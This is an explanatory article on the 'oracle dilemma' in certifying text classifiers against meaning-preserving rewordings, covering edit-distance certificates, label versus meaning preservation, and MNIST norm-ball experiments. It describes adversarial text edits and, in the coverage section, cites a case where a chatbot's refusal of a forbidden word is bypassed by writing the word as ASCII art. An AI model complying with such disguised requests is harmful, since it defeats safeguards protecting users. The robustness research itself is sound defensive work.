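# The oracle dilemma for semantic threat models in natural language

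## What a robustness certificate for text promises

A robustness certificate is a proof that a machine-learning model gives the same answer, or the correct answer, for every input in a stated set. For a model that reads text, the set usually consists of altered versions of one original text. Ideally, the set would contain every rewording an attacker might try and no edit that changes the meaning. The oracle dilemma is an argument that nobody can state such a set exactly without a judge of meaning as capable as the model. It matters to anyone who wants to prove, rather than just test, that rewording cannot fool a model.

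Most certificates for text apply to classifiers. A text classifier is a function f that takes a text x and returns one label, f(x), from a fixed list. A spam filter returns "spam" or "not spam", and a sentiment classifier returns "positive" or "negative" for a film review. Developers train the classifier on labeled texts, then measure the share of new texts it labels correctly.

That share can hide a weakness to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered, often only slightly, so that the model gets them wrong although a person would still give the original answer. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST (2025), classes the use of such inputs as an evasion attack and points out that in text they have to respect semantics. An attacker on an image classifier can shift pixels by amounts too small to see, but a reader can nearly always see a changed word, so an attacker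 on text needs a change that leaves the reader's answer the same.

Such changes are easy to find. *perturber* (Tran, 2026) describes a library of 68 text alterations from IBM Research and gives cases in which language models stopped answering exam questions correctly after a doubled space, a typo or the swap of one easily confused word for another. A separate language model had rated each altered question equivalent to the original. Averages can miss the effect. The word swap barely changed mean accuracy, but it changed around fifty of each model's answers, some from right to wrong and some from wrong to right. *Brittlebench* (2026) applied meaning-preserving changes to whole benchmarks and found that they changed both the scores and the rankings of open-weight and commercial models. According to Tran's summary, a single kind of change reversed the order of two models in 63% of cases.

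### Proof and sampling

Anyone who wants to rule out such failures has to begin with a threat model, a statement of what the attacker can do. For text, that means saying which edits the attacker can make. The threat model fixes a perturbation set S(x), the set of altered versions of x that the certificate covers. The certificate is then a proof that

for every x′ in S(x), f(x′) = f(x).

*SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) also requires the shared answer to be correct. Without this condition, a classifier that labels every text "positive" would satisfy the formula for any S(x). Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test texts that the model labels correctly and for which the proof succeeds. It can be low. *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) reports 38.80% on a set of news articles when the attacker can make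 one edit, and 13.93% with two.

A test on samples is much weaker than a certificate. The tester tries some members of S(x), perhaps the most dangerous ones a search program can find, and reports how the model did. *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (Huang, Stanforth and colleagues, 2019) measured how much such a search can miss. The attacker could make up to three typos, each replacing a letter with its neighbour on the keyboard, which gives 2,951 possible variants of the short sentence "you've seen them a million times". One model, trained specifically to resist attacks, scored 79.0% on clean sentences and 74.9% against an automated attack. Checking every variant of every sentence lowered the score to 25.8%, which means the automated attack had missed most of the failures.

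Checking every variant of a text works only when there are few of them. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) lets an attacker replace each word of a film review with a similar one, which gives the median review 10^31 variants. A certificate avoids checking them individually by proving a bound on the network's output. One way is to compute, for each layer of the network, a range that contains every value any variant could produce. If the correct label still scores highest in the worst case the final range allows, no variant can change the prediction.

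Another way is to blur the input. Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2024), in *CERT-ED*, delete each word of a text with a fixed probability p, classify what is left, repeat this thousands of times and return the most frequent label. Suppose an attacker has substituted r words. With probability p^r the deletions remove all r of them, and the remains of the original and the altered text are identical. So the vote share of any label can differ between the two texts by at most 1 − p^r. If the leading label has a share of at least μ₁ and the runner-up at most μ₂, the leader stays ahead as long as

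r ≤ log_p(1 − (μ₁ − μ₂)/2).

The same limit holds when the attacker may also insert and delete words. With p = 0.9 and a vote of 95% to 5%, the limit is five edits, and a unanimous vote would raise it only to six.

The certified radius is the largest whole number r that satisfies the bound. It is measured in edits, each of which deletes, inserts or substitutes a single word. The edit distance between two texts is the smallest number of edits that turns one into the other, and S(x) is the set of all texts within distance r of x. For one spam email the radius was three, which defeats a published attack that inserts two words. Median radii ranged from two words for news items averaging 38 words to eight for articles averaging 385. *CluCERT* (2025) applies the idea to large language models and certifies a radius counted in changed tokens, the words or pieces of words that such models process.

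A smoothing certificate is a proof only up to a stated confidence, 95% in the *CERT-ED* experiments, because the votes come from random samples. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) also note in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* that certificates are sound but not complete, meaning that the prediction is stable if the proof succeeds, but the model may still be robust if the proof fails.

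### What the set ought to contain

These certification methods do not determine which texts belong in S(x). The proof is equally valid for a badly chosen set, and progress in the field does not necessarily mean better-chosen sets. In *AdaptDel*, Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025) enlarged the median certified set by up to 30 orders of magnitude over earlier methods. They count every string of words within the radius, including nonsense, and concede that edit distance remains "a syntactic surrogate for attacks that preserve semantic similarity".

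The surrogate stands in for an oracle, written O, an idealised authority that always gives the true answer about a text. In *The King is Naked*, La Malfa and Kwiatkowska (2021) define an oracle that solves a given task for any text the task applies to and rejects all others. An oracle for the sentiment of film reviews, for example, rejects a recipe. No such oracle exists, so experiments use a panel of people instead. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) worked with images of handwritten digits and accepted a new label when 70% of their panel agreed on it. Any actual person, rule or model that decides such questions is called a judge here and, unlike the oracle, can err.

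Put to the oracle the question whether two texts say the same thing, and its answers define the meaning-preserving set M(x), which contains every text that says the same as x. Two shares then measure how well a perturbation set matches it:

coverage = |S(x) ∩ M(x)| / |M(x)|

validity = |S(x) ∩ M(x)| / |S(x)|

Coverage is the share of M(x) that lies inside S(x). When it is low, S(x) is too narrow, and an attacker can use rewordings that the proof does not cover. A certificate for substitutions in "the movie was good" covers "the film was nice" but, as La Malfa and Kwiatkowska observe, not "an enjoyable thriller". NIST gives a more extreme case, in which a chatbot refuses a request containing a forbidden word but complies when the attacker writes the word as ASCII art. The two requests mean the same thing but have almost no text in common. Validity is the share of S(x) that lies inside M(x).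 When it is low, S(x) is too broad, and the certificate guarantees that the model gives the same answer to texts with different meanings. Both shares are harder to compute than to define because M(x) has no obvious limit, so any actual figure requires a cap on length or a sample of texts.

Preserving a text's meaning is a stricter requirement than preserving its label. An edit is label-preserving when it leaves the correct answer to a particular task unchanged, whether or not the meaning changes. Turning "a dull thriller" into "a dull comedy", for example, changes the meaning but keeps the sentiment. If the answer to a task depends only on what a text says, every meaning-preserving edit is also label-preserving, but the converse is false. Papers differ in which requirement they use. Jia and colleagues choose substitutes that should keep the label, while Ye and colleagues expect theirs to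 keep the meaning. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019), which introduced the widely used attack *TextFooler*, tested both by having people label the altered texts and separately judge whether the meaning had survived. *TCAB* (2022), a large collection of attacks on text classifiers, describes label preservation as "a narrow aspect of total semantic preservation". Some attacks don't preserve even the label. One replaced "amateurish" with "enthusiastic", which reversed the true label. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020) warns that people may call two texts "similar" because only a few words differ, even when the meanings do too, and recommends asking them directly whether the changes preserve the meaning.

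### Two tablets a day

For example, suppose a classifier has to say whether the dose in a set of instructions exceeds two tablets a day. The original text x is "Take 2 tablets a day", so the correct answer is no.

"Take 3 tablets a day" is one word edit from the original, and it changes the correct answer to yes. "Take two tablets daily" is three edits away (substitute "two" for "2", substitute "daily" for "a", and delete "day"), but it means the same as the original, so the correct answer is still no. If we count only these three texts, M(x) contains the original and "Take two tablets daily". The possible radii give the following results.

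| Radius | Texts inside S(x) | Coverage | Validity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | the original | 1/2 | 1 |
| 1 or 2 | the original; "Take 3 tablets a day" | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 3 | all three | 1 | 2/3 |

A certificate with radius 0 covers only the original text, so it guarantees nothing beyond the answer the model has already given. The model could still answer yes to "Take two tablets daily", which would be a sensitivity error because its answer would change although the correct answer does not. Radius 1 or 2 leaves out that text but includes the one whose correct answer differs from the original's. Any radius of 3 or more includes both, so no radius covers the first text without the second.

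If the model is right about the original, a certificate at radius 1 guarantees an error here. It proves that the model also answers no to "Take 3 tablets a day", which is an overdose. This is an invariance error, in which the model keeps its answer although the correct answer has changed. The three texts also make the radius look better than it is. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, about 550,000 texts lie within one edit of the original. They include "Take 20 tablets a day" and "Take 2 tablets a minute", and most of the rest are not English.

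Tramèr and colleagues call the general problem distance-oracle misalignment. A distance is aligned with the oracle if, for any input, every input with the same true label is nearer to it than every input with a different one. Edit distance fails this condition if, for example, a text has a differently labeled text at distance one and a text with the same label at distance three.

A more careful set can handle these three texts with two rules, one that exchanges "2" and "two" and one that exchanges "a day" and "daily". But "Take one tablet every twelve hours" stays within the limit and "Take one tablet every eight hours" exceeds it, although they differ by only one word. To sort them, whoever writes the rules has to divide 24 by 12 and by 8, which is the work the classifier was meant to do.

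The right set also depends on the task. If the task is to decide whether a text is about medicine, all three original texts have the same label, so changing 2 tablets to 3 is harmless and radius 3 wrongly admits none of them. The topic classifier has to ignore this edit, even though the dose checker has to catch it. Restricting S(x) to M(x) would be safe for both tasks, but it would leave out many edits that the topic classifier ought to withstand, and somebody would still have to determine M(x).

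If a perturbation set is simple enough for a verifier to handle, it either misses rewordings that an attacker can use or includes edits that change the meaning. Avoiding both faults requires a judge that can decide whether any given text preserves the original meaning, and that judge would have to be as capable as the model being certified.

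## The argument, premise by premise

According to the oracle dilemma, a verifier has no better choice of set than one defined by edit distance, so changing the set would not fix the problem with the tablet instructions. The argument has five premises.

1. A certificate covers only the texts in its stated set S(x).
2. To cover the real threat, and nothing that the model ought to treat differently, S(x) has to match the meaning-preserving set M(x).
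3. Deciding without error which texts belong to M(x) is as hard as doing the model's task without error.
4. Anyone who had an error-free judge could deploy it in place of the model. If the judge is itself a model that can err, it needs a certificate too.
5. Researchers define the sets that verifiers can handle without such a judge.

The conclusion is that each of these sets is too narrow, too broad, or both.

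Premise 1 is true by definition. Premise 3 rests on a short proof, but the proof concerns labels and needs some work before it applies to meanings. The other three premises are claims about attackers, judges and verifiers, and one of them, premise 2, is stricter than it needs to be.

### The set and the threat

How much premise 1 matters depends on the attacker. Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues (2026) consider influence operations in *SoK*, a survey of formal methods for fact-checking. The operators paraphrase, re-crop and re-caption their material, and few of those changes stay within a small norm ball, the set of all inputs within a fixed numerical distance of the original. A certificate for such a ball therefore guarantees protection against only a small part of the threat. Certificates for synonym substitution cover somewhat more. Neither kind covers a real statistic attached to the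 wrong population, because the attacker has changed only the claim the statistic is meant to support. No set of altered versions of x can include that attack. The oracle dilemma concerns the easier case, in which the attacker does alter the text.

Premise 2 demands more than a certificate needs. Write L(x) for the set of all texts with the same correct label as x. For most tasks M(x) lies inside L(x), and any set between the two will do:

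M(x) ⊆ S(x) ⊆ L(x).

Such a set covers every rewording and never requires the model to give a wrong answer. In topic classification, the gap between M(x) and L(x) is enormous, and the verifier may put the edge of S(x) anywhere convenient within it. For a few tasks, M(x) isn't inside L(x). *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* gives the example of classifying a passage as Modern or Early Modern English, where changing "why" to "wherefore" can keep the meaning but change the correct label.

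Using this latitude requires knowing roughly where both boundaries are. In fact-checking, nobody seems to have written down even the inner one. Software routinely matches new claims against claims that fact-checkers have already reviewed, but Kekatos and colleagues, who surveyed 121 works, report that the field has no stated criterion for when two claims are equivalent.

### From a distance to a classifier

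The proof behind premise 3 comes from Tramèr and colleagues, who stated it for distances. Their Definition 3 is the alignment condition that edit distance failed in the tablet example. In symbols, for all inputs x, x₁ and x₂ such that O(x₁) = O(x) and O(x₂) ≠ O(x),

dist(x, x₁) < dist(x, x₂).

Their Lemma 4 is that constructing an aligned distance is as hard as constructing a classifier f with f(x) = O(x) for every x. The proof constructs each from the other.

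Given an aligned distance and one labeled example for each label, a classifier can give any new text q the label of the nearest example. If the correct label of q is y, only the example labeled y shares q's label, so alignment makes that example the nearest and the classifier labels q correctly. The same reasoning applies to every other text. (The published proof uses infinite sequences of inputs and their limits, but this comparison is enough.) Nearest-neighbour classifiers usually need many labeled examples. This one needs only one per label because anyone who could build the distance would already have had to know the correct labels.

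A perfect classifier f defines an aligned distance, with dist(x, x′) equal to 0 if f(x) = f(x′) and 1 otherwise. Texts with the same correct label are then at distance 0, and all other pairs are at distance 1. This distance is worthless for defining perturbation sets unless f is perfect. If a verifier used the model it was checking as f, S(x) would be the set of texts that the model labels the same as x, and the certificate would hold however bad the model was.

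A perturbation set needs only a yes or no for each text, not a distance, and the proof for this case is even shorter. Suppose T perfectly tests whether two texts have the same correct label, so that T(x, x′) is yes exactly when O(x) = O(x′). This is the membership test for L(x). Comparing q with one labeled example per class gives exactly one yes, and that example has the correct label of q. With k labels, k − 1 comparisons are enough, since a text that matches none of the first k − 1 examples must have the remaining label. Conversely, anyone with a perfect classifier can label both texts and see whether the labels agree.

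T sorts all texts into the right groups without the labeled examples, which only supply the groups' names. *Pairwise Supervision Can Provably Elicit a Decision Boundary* (2020) points out that with two classes of unequal size, knowing which class is larger is enough to name the groups.

"Perfect" in these proofs means right about every text, including strange ones that only an attacker would write. *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2019) proves, using strings of bits, that a perfect score on ordinary texts is not enough. Suppose the correct label is either always the first bit or always the second, and these two bits are equal in every naturally occurring string. Both rules then score 100% in training and in testing. But an attacker who flips one of the two bits makes the rules disagree. For any classifier the learner chooses, this attacker can make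 it fail on at least half of all strings under one of the two rules.

A text version would be a collection of film reviews in which the title always agrees with the last sentence. If one classifier reads only the titles and another only the last sentences, no test on unaltered reviews can distinguish them. Once an attacker has edited a title, the learner can determine which classifier is right only by using the oracle. Gourdeau and colleagues extend the result to every nontrivial class of functions. If a learner can assume nothing about the distribution of its data, no reasonable number of random examples (formally, no number polynomial in the length of the string) guarantees that it can withstand an attacker who flips a single bit.

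### From labels to meanings

So far the proof concerns labels, but premise 3 concerns meaning, which is finer-grained than any one label. Someone with a perfect test for whether two texts mean the same thing, and one labeled example per class, could therefore label only paraphrases of those examples.

Another construction closes most of the gap. Let the task again be to say whether a dose exceeds two tablets a day, and let p be the text "Take 3 tablets a day". Now consider a longer text:

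"Take 3 tablets a day if one tablet every eight hours is more than two a day, and otherwise take 1."

One tablet every eight hours is three a day, so the longer text amounts to "Take 3 tablets a day" and belongs to M(p). If "eight" is changed to "twenty-four", the text amounts to "Take 1 tablet a day", which has a different correct label, so it lies outside L(p). To decide whether such a text belongs in S(p), a judge has to solve the dosage problem inside it. Any other instruction can replace "one tablet every eight hours", so a judge that never erred about membership, even for the single original p, could be used to classify every instruction. This holds whether S(p) is M(p), L(p) or any set between them, so the latitude in premise 2 doesn't avoid the problem.

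The construction assumes a strict reading of "same meaning", on which two texts mean the same if each follows from the other. Researchers use this reading, at least in part. *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (2026) instructs a model that judges reworded questions to check that each question entails the other and that both have the same correct answer. To follow these instructions, the judge has to know something about the answers to the questions it is vetting, much as premise 3 predicts. But the instructions also forbid irrelevant additions, which would probably exclude the long tablet text. If only ordinary paraphrases count as preserving meaning, M(x) is smaller, and neither the lemma nor the construction proves that membership in this smaller set is hard to decide.

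### When the judge is a model

If an error-free judge existed, a few comparisons with labeled examples would give the right answer without the model. But if the judge were slow or expensive, as a panel of people is, a faster, cheaper model with a certificate would still be worth having. Premise 4 is therefore right that the judge could replace the model, but it is weaker as a claim that replacing the model would be economical.

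In practice the judge is often a second model. A program that searches for attacks on a classifier typically uses a similarity model to check whether an edit has kept the meaning. *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (Morris, 2020) points out that when the program reports a success, either model may have made the error. In one case the classifier's task was to determine whether "Two men are sitting down" follows from a sentence about two bearded men sitting side by side. An edit changed the statement to "Two women are standing down", and the classifier correctly switched from entailment to contradiction. The similarity model scored the edited text at 0.93, where the maximum is 1, so the program would have recorded a mistake by the classifier.

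Morris called these cases second-order adversarial examples and searched for them by replacing three words of a text with their antonyms. The search counted a success if the similarity score stayed above the threshold. It succeeded less than half as often as ordinary attacks on the classifiers, so the similarity models were harder to fool than the models they were helping to test. But antonyms still fooled them in some cases, even though swapping in antonyms is one of the crudest ways to change a text's meaning.

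Newer judges also err. *Jagged Judges* (2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude 4.6 Opus, on tasks such as safety classification and toxicity detection, using items chosen because judges were likely to be unsure about them. On average, each model changed between 2% and 9% of its verdicts when the researchers only repeated the question, added a random string to the prompt or swapped the order of two arguments. In *Decodability Is Not Validity* (2026), two language models screened edits that were supposed to change the opinion of food or service in a text. Their joint rule rejected 84% of the edits that had failed to change the opinion, but also half of those that had succeeded.

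Certifying the judge would require a second judge, which would raise the same problem. The certificate would prove that the judge's verdict on a pair of texts stays the same for every pair in some set. Somebody has to choose that set by judging which changes to a pair leave the right verdict unchanged.

### Sets built without a judge

*A Theoretical Framework for Robustness of (Deep) Classifiers against Adversarial Examples* (2016) defines an adversarial example in terms of an oracle, a noise-free process that generates the true labels for one task. Experimenters had no such process, so, as *Adversarial Gain* (2018) explains, they relied on assumptions about distance, in effect that inputs close together should receive the same label.

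For text, distance is often measured between embeddings, the lists of numbers a model uses to represent words. Chen, Ji and Evans (2022) applied the idea of distance-oracle misalignment to text in *Balanced Adversarial Training*. They gave each word a list of allowed substitutes, its nearest neighbours in an embedding with a minimum similarity of 0.8. Their S(x) contains every sentence that these substitutions can produce. They concede that a substitution can change the meaning, as when "the whole race of human kind" becomes "the whole competition of human kind". La Malfa and Kwiatkowska explain that a stricter threshold may not help, because embeddings place words close together if they occur in similar contexts, and "good" and "bad" occur in very similar ones.

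Verifiers can also work with a region of embedding space instead of a list of words. *NLP Verification* (2024) found that even regions that pass verification can contain sentences with a different meaning, because the methods rely on geometry, which doesn't fully capture meaning. It recommends that researchers report this error next to the share of regions they verify. Regions built from meaning-preserving edits fit the meaning better, but somebody has to supply the edits.

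*Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) acknowledges this. Its scheme takes as inputs a finite list of meaning-preserving edits of x and a finite list of meaning-changing ones. The certificate compares the largest embedding distance from x to any meaning-preserving edit with the smallest distance from x to any meaning-changing edit. If the smallest exceeds the largest, the embedding separates the two lists. This check is only arithmetic, and all the judgments about meaning are made beforehand, when the lists are compiled.

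The lemma makes it implausible that a simple rule would match the oracle's answers by chance. If a rule that took little computation gave S(x) = L(x) for every x, then that rule and one labeled example per class would make a perfect classifier that took just as little. With edit distance as the rule, a spam filter would need only one sample of spam, and would flag whatever lay within r edits of it. Nobody expects such a filter to work, so the set must be wrong for some texts.

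"For some texts" is weaker than the stated conclusion that every set is faulty. For an individual x, a simple set may match L(x) closely enough. On a literal reading, every set with a length limit is too narrow, because a writer can always repeat a sentence without changing what the text says. But this is not very interesting, since an attacker may gain nothing from the repetition.

For sets defined by a radius, the conclusion holds at every text where the distance is misaligned. Suppose x₁ has the same label as x, x₂ has a different label, and x₁ is at least as far from x as x₂ is. Then every radius that includes x₁ also includes x₂. Tramèr and colleagues write ε*(x) for the distance from x to the nearest input with a different label, ignoring inputs that have no label. A radius below ε*(x) excludes x₁, which the model may then get wrong. A radius of ε*(x) or more includes a text with a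 different label. In the tablet example, ε*(x) is one edit.

### What the proof leaves open

Alignment is a global condition because it compares x with every text that shares its label, however remote. A one-line rave review, for example, has to be nearer to a long, admiring essay than to a one-line negative review. But a certificate for x only needs a suitable set around x, so someone can choose a small neighbourhood, such as all texts within three edits, and sort only the texts inside it.

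*On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples* (2021) develops a local requirement of this kind. It takes the largest ball around each x on which the best possible predictor gives a constant label, and requires the trained model to give a constant label there too. The radius then varies from text to text, and the best predictor always meets the requirement. But nobody has the best predictor, so the paper notes that one cannot straightforwardly estimate the resulting loss from data, and it proposes a substitute.

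Local judgments can also be combined to classify a text. Suppose a task has two labels and a judge is always right about whether two texts one edit apart have the same label. We can classify a text q by starting from a text whose label is known and changing it into q one word at a time, switching the label whenever the judge finds a difference. The final label is correct. This method fails if every route between the two texts passes through nonsense, which has no correct label, and it doesn't extend directly to three or more labels. So judging the neighbourhood of one text can be much easier than the task, but judging the neighbourhood of every text a user might submit may not be.

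The lemma also concerns only exact sets, and nothing follows from it about sets that are nearly right. *Pairwise Supervision* has a result that looks like the missing piece. Take a classifier for two equally or unequally common labels that is wrong on a share e of texts, and judge pairs by whether its two labels agree. The judgment is wrong when the classifier errs on exactly one of the two texts, so the share of random pairs judged wrongly is

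E = 2e(1 − e).

Solving for e gives (1 − √(1 − 2E))/2, provided the classifier is right more than half the time. If E is 1%, e is about 0.5%, so if a judge of this kind is nearly perfect on pairs, the classifier it is built from is nearly perfect on texts. But the pairs in the theorem are random, while an attacker picks x′ to be close to x and hard to judge. Two random texts are almost never one edit apart, so a judge could be wrong about every pair that is and its average error would barely change.

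"As hard as" also leaves open how hard the task is. If the task is to say whether a text contains the word "refund", a one-line program is the oracle, L(x) is easy to compute, and there is no dilemma. The same is true of dosage instructions if everyone has to write them as a number of tablets and a number of hours. By Lemma 4, the classifier and the distance are either both feasible to compute or both infeasible. The dilemma arises for tasks where people use learned models because nobody can write down the rule.

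### Two failures with different consequences

A certificate that is too narrow differs greatly from one that is too broad. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018) show this difference in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* by separating three definitions of a successful attack. In these definitions, x′ is an altered version of x and f is the model.

| The attack succeeds if | Name | What a tester has to know |
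|---|---|---|
| f(x′) ≠ f(x) | prediction change | only the model's outputs |
| f(x′) ≠ O(x) | corrupted instance | the correct label of the original |
| f(x′) ≠ O(x′) | error region | the correct label of every altered text |

A certificate rules out prediction change for all of S(x). If the model is right about x, the certificate also rules out the corrupted-instance condition. Only the error-region condition requires the model to be wrong about x′. The three conditions coincide if the model is right about x and every text in S(x) has the same correct label as x. Diochnos and colleagues call the second assumption truth proximity. When they compared the definitions on a simple class of problems without it, the results sometimes differed significantly.

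If S(x) contains all of M(x), a model that passes the certificate gives the same answer to every rewording, whatever else S(x) contains. If S(x) leaves out part of M(x), the certificate is still true of the texts it covers, but the model's behaviour on the omitted rewordings is unknown and may be good. Testing or a larger S(x) can cover some of those rewordings.

Suppose S(x) contains a text z with O(z) ≠ O(x). A perfectly accurate classifier assigns O(x) to the original and O(z) to the altered text. Its output changes within S(x), so it must fail the certificate. A model that passes gives both texts the same label, so it is wrong about at least one of them, as in the overdose example. Neither further training nor a stronger verifier can produce a model that passes and labels both texts correctly, so z has to be removed from S(x).

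Gourdeau and colleagues make the same point with two measures of risk. "Constant in the ball" risk is the probability that an attacker can find a text in the ball around x whose predicted label differs from the correct label of x. "Exact in the ball" risk is the probability that an attacker can find a text in the ball that the model labels incorrectly. On the constant measure, even the true labeling function can have a risk above zero. Their extreme case is parity, where the label depends on whether the number of ones among certain bits is odd or even. Flipping any of these bits changes the correct label, so the true function has a risk of 100% at radius 1. Similarly, if inserting "not" reverses the correct answer for every sentence in a test, a perfect classifier has a certified accuracy of zero against one inserted word.

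The exact measure has no such flaw, since the true function always has zero risk. But to compute it, a tester needs the oracle's answer for every text in the ball. The constant measure requires only the label that came with x, which is a good reason for its popularity.

This also limits how well any model should score. Let q be the share of test texts whose S(x) includes a label-changing text. A perfect classifier fails certification on all of them, so its certified accuracy is at most 1 − q. If q is 30% and a model has a reported certified accuracy of 85%, then at least 15% of the test texts are certified even though their S(x) includes a label-changing text. For each of those, the certificate proves that the model is wrong about some text in S(x).

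If S(x) is too broad, a failed certificate also becomes harder to interpret, because a change of answer within the set may be correct. Any such change would be a sensitivity error if every text in S(x) had the same correct label as x. *Adversarial Gain* mentions sentences on the border between two sentiments, where a small edit can justify a different label, and notes that people sometimes changed their answers when researchers showed them altered texts.

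Enlarging S(x) to catch more attacks makes all of this worse. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) considers both measures when the set includes every possible input. In that case, the true labeling function has the lowest exact-in-the-ball risk, while a classifier that gives every input the same label has the lowest constant-in-the-ball risk. Even with a much smaller set, a model can be certified as robust by ignoring differences that matter, as Tramèr and colleagues found with classifiers of handwritten digits.

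## The precedent of norm balls for images

Research on adversarial examples in neural networks began with images, and there a "small change" soon came to mean a change inside a norm ball. A grey image is a list of numbers, one per pixel, running from 0 for black to 1 for white. A norm measures the size of a change to that list. The max norm, written L∞, is the largest change to any single pixel. The L2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. L0, which is a norm only by courtesy, counts the pixels that differ. The ball of radius ε around an image x is then

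S(x) = {x′ : ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε}.

In a max-norm ball of radius 0.3, an attacker may shift every pixel at once, each by up to 0.3.

### A toy problem

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gave the first argument for the max norm, based on how images are stored. Digital images often use only 8 bits per pixel and so discard any difference smaller than 1/255 of the range. There is no reason for a classifier to treat two images differently if every pixel differs by less than that. This holds whatever the images show, so the argument needs no oracle.

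It also justifies only tiny balls. For MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits in 28-by-28-pixel images, the same paper used a radius of 0.25, about 64 times larger. Goodfellow and colleagues justified this radius differently, explaining in a footnote that each pixel roughly means "ink" or "no ink" and that people can still read the altered digits. This reason relies on a judgment about labels. At this radius, a one-step attack, which moves each pixel by ε in whichever direction raises the classifier's error, made one network misclassify 89.4% of digits. Adversarial training, which adds attacked images to the training data, cut the figure to 17.9%. Such training needs a label for every altered image, and Goodfellow and colleagues wrote that theirs came from a "heuristic labeler that copies labels from nearby points".

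Goodfellow (2018) explained the reasoning more fully in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*. Testing a classifier on arbitrary images would require people to label them all, which is slow and expensive. Copying a test image's label to every image in a ball around it is automatic. The radius should be as large as possible without changing the class, because a larger ball tests the classifier on more images. Goodfellow considered it a misconception that the changes have to be invisible. He called this setup a toy game, useful for basic research but irrelevant to most practical purposes.

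The same lecture compared how well different norms work for copying an image's label to nearby images. With the 1s left out, since many look like 7s, the closest pair of differently labeled MNIST digits in the L2 norm was a 4 and a 9 at distance 2.83. Random noise of up to 0.3 per pixel left a 4 readable but moved it 4.8 in L2, so an L2 ball large enough to include the noisy 4 could also include a different digit. The max norm did better, since the noise measured 0.3 and the closest differently labeled pair was 0.76 apart.

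But a ball contains every possible image within its radius, including ones that are in no data set. Averaging the 4 and the 9 that are 0.76 apart, pixel by pixel, gives an image that is 0.38 from each. That image can't be both a 4 and a 9, so the ball of radius 0.38 around at least one of them contains an image that does not share the original's label, although it may not be a readable digit.

The norm ball became the standard anyway. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), whose training method many later defences extend, adopted it as a "natural notion" and left fuller accounts of visual similarity to future research. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, including Goodfellow, counted well over fifty papers on defences that used essentially the same rules. They looked for a real product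 or service whose attackers would have to make undetectable changes, and found none. People who illegally stream a boxing match can crop the picture because their viewers don't mind, spammers can compose an image from scratch, and anyone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over.

The ball also leaves out changes that hardly affect a viewer, so in the terms used for text, it has low coverage. Moving a picture sideways by one pixel looks like a subtle change, but for most pictures it is a large one in any of these norms. Gilmer and colleagues took the best defended digit classifier of the time, which had withstood repeated attacks at radius 0.3, and reduced its accuracy to 0% by altering only the background around each digit. An attacker who drew a single line across the image at a random angle needed a median of six tries to find an error.

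Researchers had hoped that a defence which solved the toy problem would also work outside the ball. Goodfellow called the outcome disappointing. The best defences, including certified ones, came from directly optimising the score inside the ball, and they did not carry over to other changes.

### The digit experiments

Tramèr and colleagues examined the opposite fault, where the ball includes images it should exclude. They used MNIST because it was the only image dataset on which anyone had trained models to withstand large perturbations, and many researchers considered it close to solved.

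Their program started with a test digit, say an 8, and gathered all training images with other labels. It rotated these by up to 20 degrees, shifted them by up to 6 pixels, and sheared and resized them, on the assumption that such changes don't turn one digit into another. Then it picked the version closest to the 8, perhaps a 3.

One attack tried to alter as few pixels as possible. The program marked the pixels where the 8 and the 3 differed by more than half the brightness range and grouped them into clusters. Some clusters turn the 8 into a 3 while others only thicken a stroke, so the program tried every combination. An image-generating network scored how plausible each result looked as a digit. The successful images differed from the originals in about 26 of 784 pixels on average. The other attack moved all the pixels of the original towards a chosen target digit, each by at most 0.3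 or 0.4. One of the researchers also altered 50 random test digits by hand, in an image editor that enforced the limit.

No classifier was involved up to this point. Forty people stood in for the oracle. Each labeled 100 digits, half of them unaltered, and an alteration succeeded if at least 70% of evaluators agreed on a label other than the original. The evaluators were reliable on unaltered digits. They agreed unanimously on 98 of 100 images, and more than 90% agreed on the other two.

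| Permitted change | Who made it | Images whose label people changed |
|---|---|---|
| none | | 0% |
| few pixels, by any amount | program | 55% |
| every pixel, by up to 0.3 | program | 21% |
| every pixel, by up to 0.3 | a person | 26% |
| every pixel, by up to 0.4 | program | 37% |
| every pixel, by up to 0.4 | a person | 88% |

These are lower bounds on how many balls contain a label-changing image, because such an image may exist even when the program fails to produce one. At radius 0.4, a person with an editor succeeded more than twice as often as the program.

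The researchers then tested a classifier whose developers had proved that, for at least 87% of test digits, it gives the original label to every image within 0.4 of the original. On the 100 automated images at that radius, it matched the original label 96% of the time, but it matched the label that people gave to the altered image only 63% of the time. On the handmade images, it agreed with people 12% of the time. The proof is correct, but people had relabeled 37% of the automated images and 88% of the handmade ones, and a model that keeps the original label is wrong about nearly all of those.

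The 87% certified accuracy is too high for any correct classifier. If the 50 handmade digits are typical, about 88% of the balls at this radius contain a label-changing image, so a perfect classifier's certified accuracy could be at most about 12%. For at least 75% of test images, then, the certificate proves that the model mislabels some digit in the ball that people can read.

Other defences, which came with no certificate, had the same fault. The next table gives results at radius 0.3 for an undefended network and three defended ones. "ABS" and "Binary-ABS" are two versions of a defence designed for these digits.

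| Model | Accuracy under attack, by the original labels | Agreement with people on label-changing images |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0% | 33% |
| ABS | 8% | 14% |
| Binary-ABS | 77% | 0% |
| Adversarially trained at radius 0.3 | 92% | 0% |

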